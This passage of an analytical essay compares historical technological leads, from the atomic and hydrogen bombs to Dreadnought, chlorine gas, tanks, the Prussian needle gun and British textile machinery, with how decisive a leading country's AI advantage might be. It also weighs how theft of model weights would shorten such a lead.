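In November 1950, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of the time. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies together saved the Soviets about two years. Holloway, quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), believes stolen secrets saved them months or even years.

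If espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, the American monopoly would have lasted 61 to 73 months without it, so theft shortened the monopoly by between a fifth and a third. The saving may have been smaller, because the Soviet Union could not use a finished design until it had plutonium, and its physicists might have produced their own design in the meantime. But Kurchatov wrote that espionage had let him skip many laborious stages of research, including some on how to make the material.

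The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. An intelligence estimate of October 1946 put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1953 as a likely date, nearly four years after the actual test in August 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a group of physicists who came closer, predicting around 1951. But the Nobel laureate Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970. An American leader who relied on these forecasts to plan a slow use of the monopoly would have run out of time.

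#### Proposals to use it

Some Americans wanted to make the monopoly permanent. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, tried to buy up the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. A few weeks later he wrote that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons before that enemy became a threat. For several years, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

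The American government tried diplomacy instead. In June 1946, it proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work, with inspections and penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan, which would have frozen the Soviet project while America still knew how to build more bombs.

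Threats did not work much better. Holloway says that Soviet policy had two priorities, to build a bomb quickly and to deny the United States any diplomatic benefit from having one first. Stalin told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves. In June 1948, he blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but none could carry an atomic bomb. An airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade.

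#### Too few bombs

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. It used two in tests in 1946. The bombs were stored in pieces, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble each one. Only about thirty aircraft could carry them.

In the discussion under Katja Grace's summary, one reader suggested the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year of its nuclear monopoly and quickly building more bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany. In May 1949, a committee of American officers examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but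 concluded the attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning western Europe. The United States did not have 133 bombs until the last year of its monopoly.

A single strike on the Soviet bomb project might have needed far fewer weapons, but the United States had little idea where the project was. A longer war might also have gone differently, since the Soviet Union could not attack American cities and America could have kept producing bombs. But the American public had just finished a world war, and the government was sending soldiers home. The monopoly therefore failed to become decisive for several reasons, only some of which a more ruthless government would have removed.

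The prospect of a monopoly may even have encouraged the theft. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some of the spies acted not for money but because they feared what would happen if only one side had the bomb, including a Western attack on the Soviet Union. Employees who believe their AI company is about to help one country dominate the others could steal its model for similar reasons.

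### The hydrogen bomb

The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union. This time the stolen information was wrong. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb in 1946 and later told the Soviet Union about the design discussed there. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) quotes a secret 1952 history by Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe wrote that work in 1950 had shown that every important point of the 1946 programme was wrong. A rival that followed that programme would have wasted a great deal of effort.

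According to a National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, the Soviet Union set up two hydrogen bomb teams in 1948 and gave Klaus Fuchs's information to only one of them. The other team included Andrei Sakharov, who invented a different design. The Soviet Union tested his design in August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. The American test the previous November had yielded ten megatons, about 25 times as much.

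Historians disagree about how the Soviet Union then found the full design. Hirsch and Mathews suggest that Soviet scientists worked it out from radioactive debris of the 1952 test, and Bethe thought this could explain the three-year interval. Documents that came out later are evidence against this explanation. Holloway says that Soviet officials were not even sure the 1952 test had involved fusion. The Soviet Union collected debris from an American test in 1954, but learned from it only that such a powerful bomb was possible. In November 1955 the project's leaders wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea, but guessed from the size of the explosions that they had.

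Knowing that a rival has succeeded can shorten the time it takes to catch up, and so can a rival's announcement that it will try. For months, Beria had ignored his scientists' recommendation to build a hydrogen bomb, but he acted on it within weeks of President Truman announcing in 1950 that America would build one.

The lead was not decisive in itself, but a huge build-up followed it. Holloway puts the total power of the American arsenal at about 70 megatons in 1953 and thousands of megatons four years later. He cites a later study by a Russian weapons laboratory, which found that America could not have won a war with the roughly 1,000 atomic bombs it had in 1953, but could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert with its 1957 arsenal. By 1957, the Soviet Union had tested the same kind of bomb. American superiority was greatest after the lead in knowledge had ended, because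 America had built about ten times as many weapons as the Soviet Union.

### HMS *Dreadnought*

In December 1906, the British navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than any other battleship and carried ten heavy guns where earlier ones had four. Germany's first equivalent, SMS *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909. Britain had built its ship in secret and in little more than a year, so the German navy had to stop and redesign its own. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which was too small for the new ships, finishing in 1914.

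Britain could have used those 34 months to attack the German fleet, and its top admiral, John Fisher, suggested this to the king. The government never seriously considered it and used the time to build more of the new ships. Britain had four by the time Germany had one. But *Dreadnought* had made Britain's large fleet of older battleships much less valuable, so Germany had less to catch up with.

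Germany never caught up in numbers. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, Britain had 28 of the new battleships and Germany had 16. The battle had no clear winner, but Britain kept control of the sea and continued its blockade of Germany because it had been able to build more ships over ten years. Its three-year lead in design helped it stay ahead, but did not decide a battle or change which country had the strongest navy.

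### Chlorine and tanks

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released about 150 tons of chlorine gas towards the French lines. The defenders had no protection, and those who could fled, leaving a gap of about four miles. The German commanders had regarded the attack as a trial and had few reserves ready to advance through the gap. Within days, Allied soldiers had some protection from breathing through wet cloths, and proper gas masks followed over the next months. Britain released its own chlorine on 25 September, but the wind blew some of it back over British troops.

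Germany's lead in using chlorine gas as a weapon lasted five months, but the lead lost most of its value within weeks. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical, so Britain could copy the attack without learning any secret. Germany gained ground near Ypres with the gas but did not take the town, and neither side won the war with it.

Tanks gave Britain a longer lead over Germany. Britain first used them on 15 September 1916, during the Battle of the Somme. It had 49 available, and about a third of them broke down or got stuck before reaching the start line. Germany first used tanks it had built itself in March 1918, eighteen months later. It completed about twenty of its main model and relied more on captured British tanks. During those eighteen months, German troops learned to stop tanks with field guns, wider trenches and armour-piercing bullets.

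Britain used its lead to build more tanks and learn how to fight with them. At Cambrai in November 1917, more than 400 tanks helped the army advance up to five miles in a day, but German counterattacks recovered most of the ground within two weeks. At Amiens in August 1918, Britain began with over 400 fighting tanks and had six in working order four days later. Tanks contributed to this important victory, along with better artillery tactics, aircraft and a weakened German army, but they did not decide the war by themselves.

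In both cases the leader gave up surprise in a small first attack. Critics then and since have said the leader should have waited until it could attack on a large scale. But commanders had good reason to doubt an untested weapon, and waiting would have given the enemy longer to discover it. A state with a new AI cyberweapon would face the same choice, since its first attack would also show the rival what to defend against.

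### Prussia's breech-loading rifle

In 1866, Prussia defeated Austria in about seven weeks. Prussian infantry carried the Dreyse needle gun, which loaded from the rear of the barrel. A soldier could fire it several times as fast as the Austrian muzzle-loading rifle, and he could reload it while lying down. Austrian officers added to the Prussian advantage by ordering massed bayonet charges. At Königgrätz, the decisive battle, Prussia lost about 9,000 men, while Austria and its Saxon allies lost about 44,000, including prisoners.

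This lead helped Prussia win the war and replace Austria as the main influence over the other German states. But the lead was a long one, as Prussia had adopted the rifle in 1841. Austria could see the weapon in use when it fought alongside Prussia against Denmark in 1864. The Austrian army chose not to copy it, partly because of the cost and partly because officers feared that soldiers would waste ammunition.

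Other countries quickly copied Prussia's breech-loading rifle after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866. France adopted one with about twice the range less than two months after the battle of Königgrätz, and Austria began converting its old rifles within a year. When Prussia and its allies fought France in 1870, the French had the better rifle but lost. Prussia had better artillery by then, and in both wars it moved its troops efficiently by rail and had a more capable general staff. The rifle therefore probably contributed less to the 1866 victory than it seems.

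China's government and companies are already working hard to match American models, so an AI leader can hardly count on a rival ignoring the technology for 25 years.

### Britain's secret machines

Britain tried to protect an entire industry. In 1719 it banned skilled workers from emigrating to work in foreign industries, and in 1774 it banned the export of textile machinery. Neither ban worked for long. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machinery largely from memory. His mill in Rhode Island opened at the end of 1790, nineteen years after the first English mill of its kind. British engineers also built machines in Belgium and France. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports in 1843.

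Kokotajlo mentions this failure and argues that an economy leaks more than an AI project does, because far more people know its secrets. That is true, but Dean estimates that about a thousand employees have access to a leading AI company's best methods, and one emigrant, Slater, was enough to take British methods abroad. The British case resembles the spread of AI methods through hiring more than the theft of a finished model, because an emigrant took his knowledge with him but had to rebuild every machine.

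Britain still led the world in manufacturing for much of the nineteenth century, even though others had learned its secrets, because they could not take its coal, capital and skilled workforce as well. That lead gave Britain a large empire and a powerful navy, but never control of the other great powers.

### Why some rivals copy quickly

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains the spread of military innovations by how much money they require, especially if the new equipment has no civilian use, and how much an armed force has to change its training, careers and ways of fighting. An innovation that requires a lot of both money and change spreads slowly, and the country that adopts it first keeps its advantage longer.

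The theory fits these cases fairly well. Chlorine was cheap and needed little reorganisation, so Britain copied it in five months. *Dreadnought* was expensive, but a country with shipyards and a battle fleet could use such ships much as it had used the old ones. Austria could afford breech-loading rifles in 1866 but had not changed its tactics to suit them. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal, yet the Soviet Union did not have to rebuild its armed forces to drop a few from aircraft.

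A country with enough chips could run a stolen AI model cheaply, but using it throughout an army would require much more reorganisation. By Horowitz's reasoning, theft would close the gap in hacking or AI research much sooner than the gap in overall military power.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the equipment itself has also become harder to copy, so imitation no longer saves much time or money. Germany could match *Dreadnought* in three years, but they find that China has struggled to match American fighter aircraft because modern weapons are far more complex. In *War on the Rocks*, they explain that a tiny flaw can make an aircraft fail or expose it to enemy defences, and that finding such flaws takes years of testing. A stolen blueprint shows what the finished part should look like, but only the engineers and factories that have made it before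 have much of the skill needed to make it.

Although China had a good deal of stolen information, its first stealth fighter entered service more than eleven years after America's F-22 and used Russian engines at first. In 2016, a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal data on American military aircraft.

Imperfect copies can still matter, though. Testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* says that most Chinese weapons were still uncompetitive a decade earlier. Investment, better manufacturing and espionage had since made many of them good enough for foreign buyers, at much lower prices. A rival may not need to match the best aircraft if it can build twice as many that are slightly worse.

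### Does a perfect copy escape the problem?

A weapon can be hard to reproduce even with a finished example to copy. Three American B-29 bombers landed intact in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and Stalin ordered an exact copy. Soviet engineers took one apart and studied every piece, but their factories used different materials and metric measurements. The copy first flew in May 1947, almost three years after the first B-29 arrived.

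Stealing model weights avoids this difficulty almost completely. A copied file is identical to the original, and a thief can check that no part of it has changed. The thief can then run the model without the skill that went into training it, much as German crews could use captured British tanks without knowing how to build them. Stolen weights are more like those tanks than the ones Germany built itself, except that weights can also be copied many times.

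Living things are a closer comparison to a stolen model, because they reproduce. In 1876, the British explorer Henry Wickham took about 70,000 rubber seeds in one voyage from Brazil, which then produced most of the world's rubber. Only a few thousand germinated, but that was enough to start plantations in Asia. The trees took more than thirty years to grow, but by the First World War the plantations produced more rubber than the Amazon, ending Brazil's monopoly. A thief who already has the chips can use a stolen model without such a delay.

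A thief who wants something the stolen file does not contain, such as the know-how to train a better model or a finished weapon that the model has designed, still faces the difficulty that Gilli and Gilli describe. Stealing weights is therefore more like stealing the bomb's designers than stealing the bomb. The Soviet Union already had good physicists in 1945, so more designers would have helped it somewhat, but it would still have had to find uranium.

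### How far the pattern carries over

The table compares the seven cases. Each lead is the time until the main rival first tested or used the technology, unless the table says otherwise.

| Case | Length of lead | How the rival caught up | What the leader did with it | What it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 49 months | Theft, its own physicists and a huge effort to find uranium | Ended the war with Japan, then sought international control and built slowly | Hastened Japan's defeat, but gave no lasting dominance over the USSR |
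| Hydrogen bomb | 36 months | Mostly its own research | Built a much larger arsenal | Nothing by itself |
| HMS *Dreadnought* | 34 months | Built its own version | Built more ships | Helped to preserve an existing advantage |
| Chlorine | 5 months to copy, weeks to defend | Ordinary industry, then masks | Made a limited attack | Part of one battle |
| Tanks | 18 months | Built a few, captured more and learned to stop them | Built more and improved its tactics | Contributed to several battles |
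| Needle gun | 25 years from adoption to the war | Switched to breech-loaders after losing | Equipped and trained its whole army | Helped to decide a war and the balance of power in Germany |
| Textile machinery | About 19 years | Hired or attracted people who knew it | Built a large industry | Long economic leadership without control of rivals |

These seven cases are too few to support a percentage, and they were not selected at random. In these cases, being the first to know how to make something gave the leader little advantage until it had made a lot of it, and by then the rival had usually responded. The atomic bomb ended a war within a month of its first test only because Japan was already close to defeat and had no way to retaliate.

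Faster research would not necessarily change this. If everything from 1945 on had happened ten times as fast in both countries, the American monopoly would have lasted five months instead of 49, and the United States would have ended it with the same number of bombs, too few to be sure of winning. If research alone had been faster, with mines, reactors and factories working at their actual speed, the outcome would probably have been much the same, because a shortage of ideas was not limiting either arsenal. Kokotajlo's thirty-year standard for conquest becomes easier to reach only if the leader speeds up and its rivals do not.

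If the United States alone had done both research and production ten times as fast, it would have had more than 1,000 atomic bombs and a tested hydrogen bomb by the spring of 1946, instead of mid-1953. It would have had its 1957 arsenal before the end of 1946, nearly three years before the first Soviet test. A lead that large might well have been decisive, but no state in these seven cases had one.

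AI could produce such a difference between countries because it may speed up its own development, which rifles and battleships did not do. But theft also threatens this kind of lead more than it threatened earlier ones. Fuchs could give Moscow the design of the bomb, but not the American reactors that made the design useful. Someone who steals an AI that does research gets part of what makes the leader faster. The main things the thief would still lack are the leader's chips and factories.

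The historical record is a good guide to advantages that a leader has to build, such as missile defences or fleets of drones, and it is strong evidence that a lead of a few months in these would not be decisive. It is a weaker guide to attacks that need only software. The nearest precedent for those is chlorine, which Germany could prepare quickly from what its industry already made, and which opened a four-mile gap in the Allied line in an afternoon. The Allies had a crude defence within days, but an attacker that was ready to advance could have exploited the gap before then.
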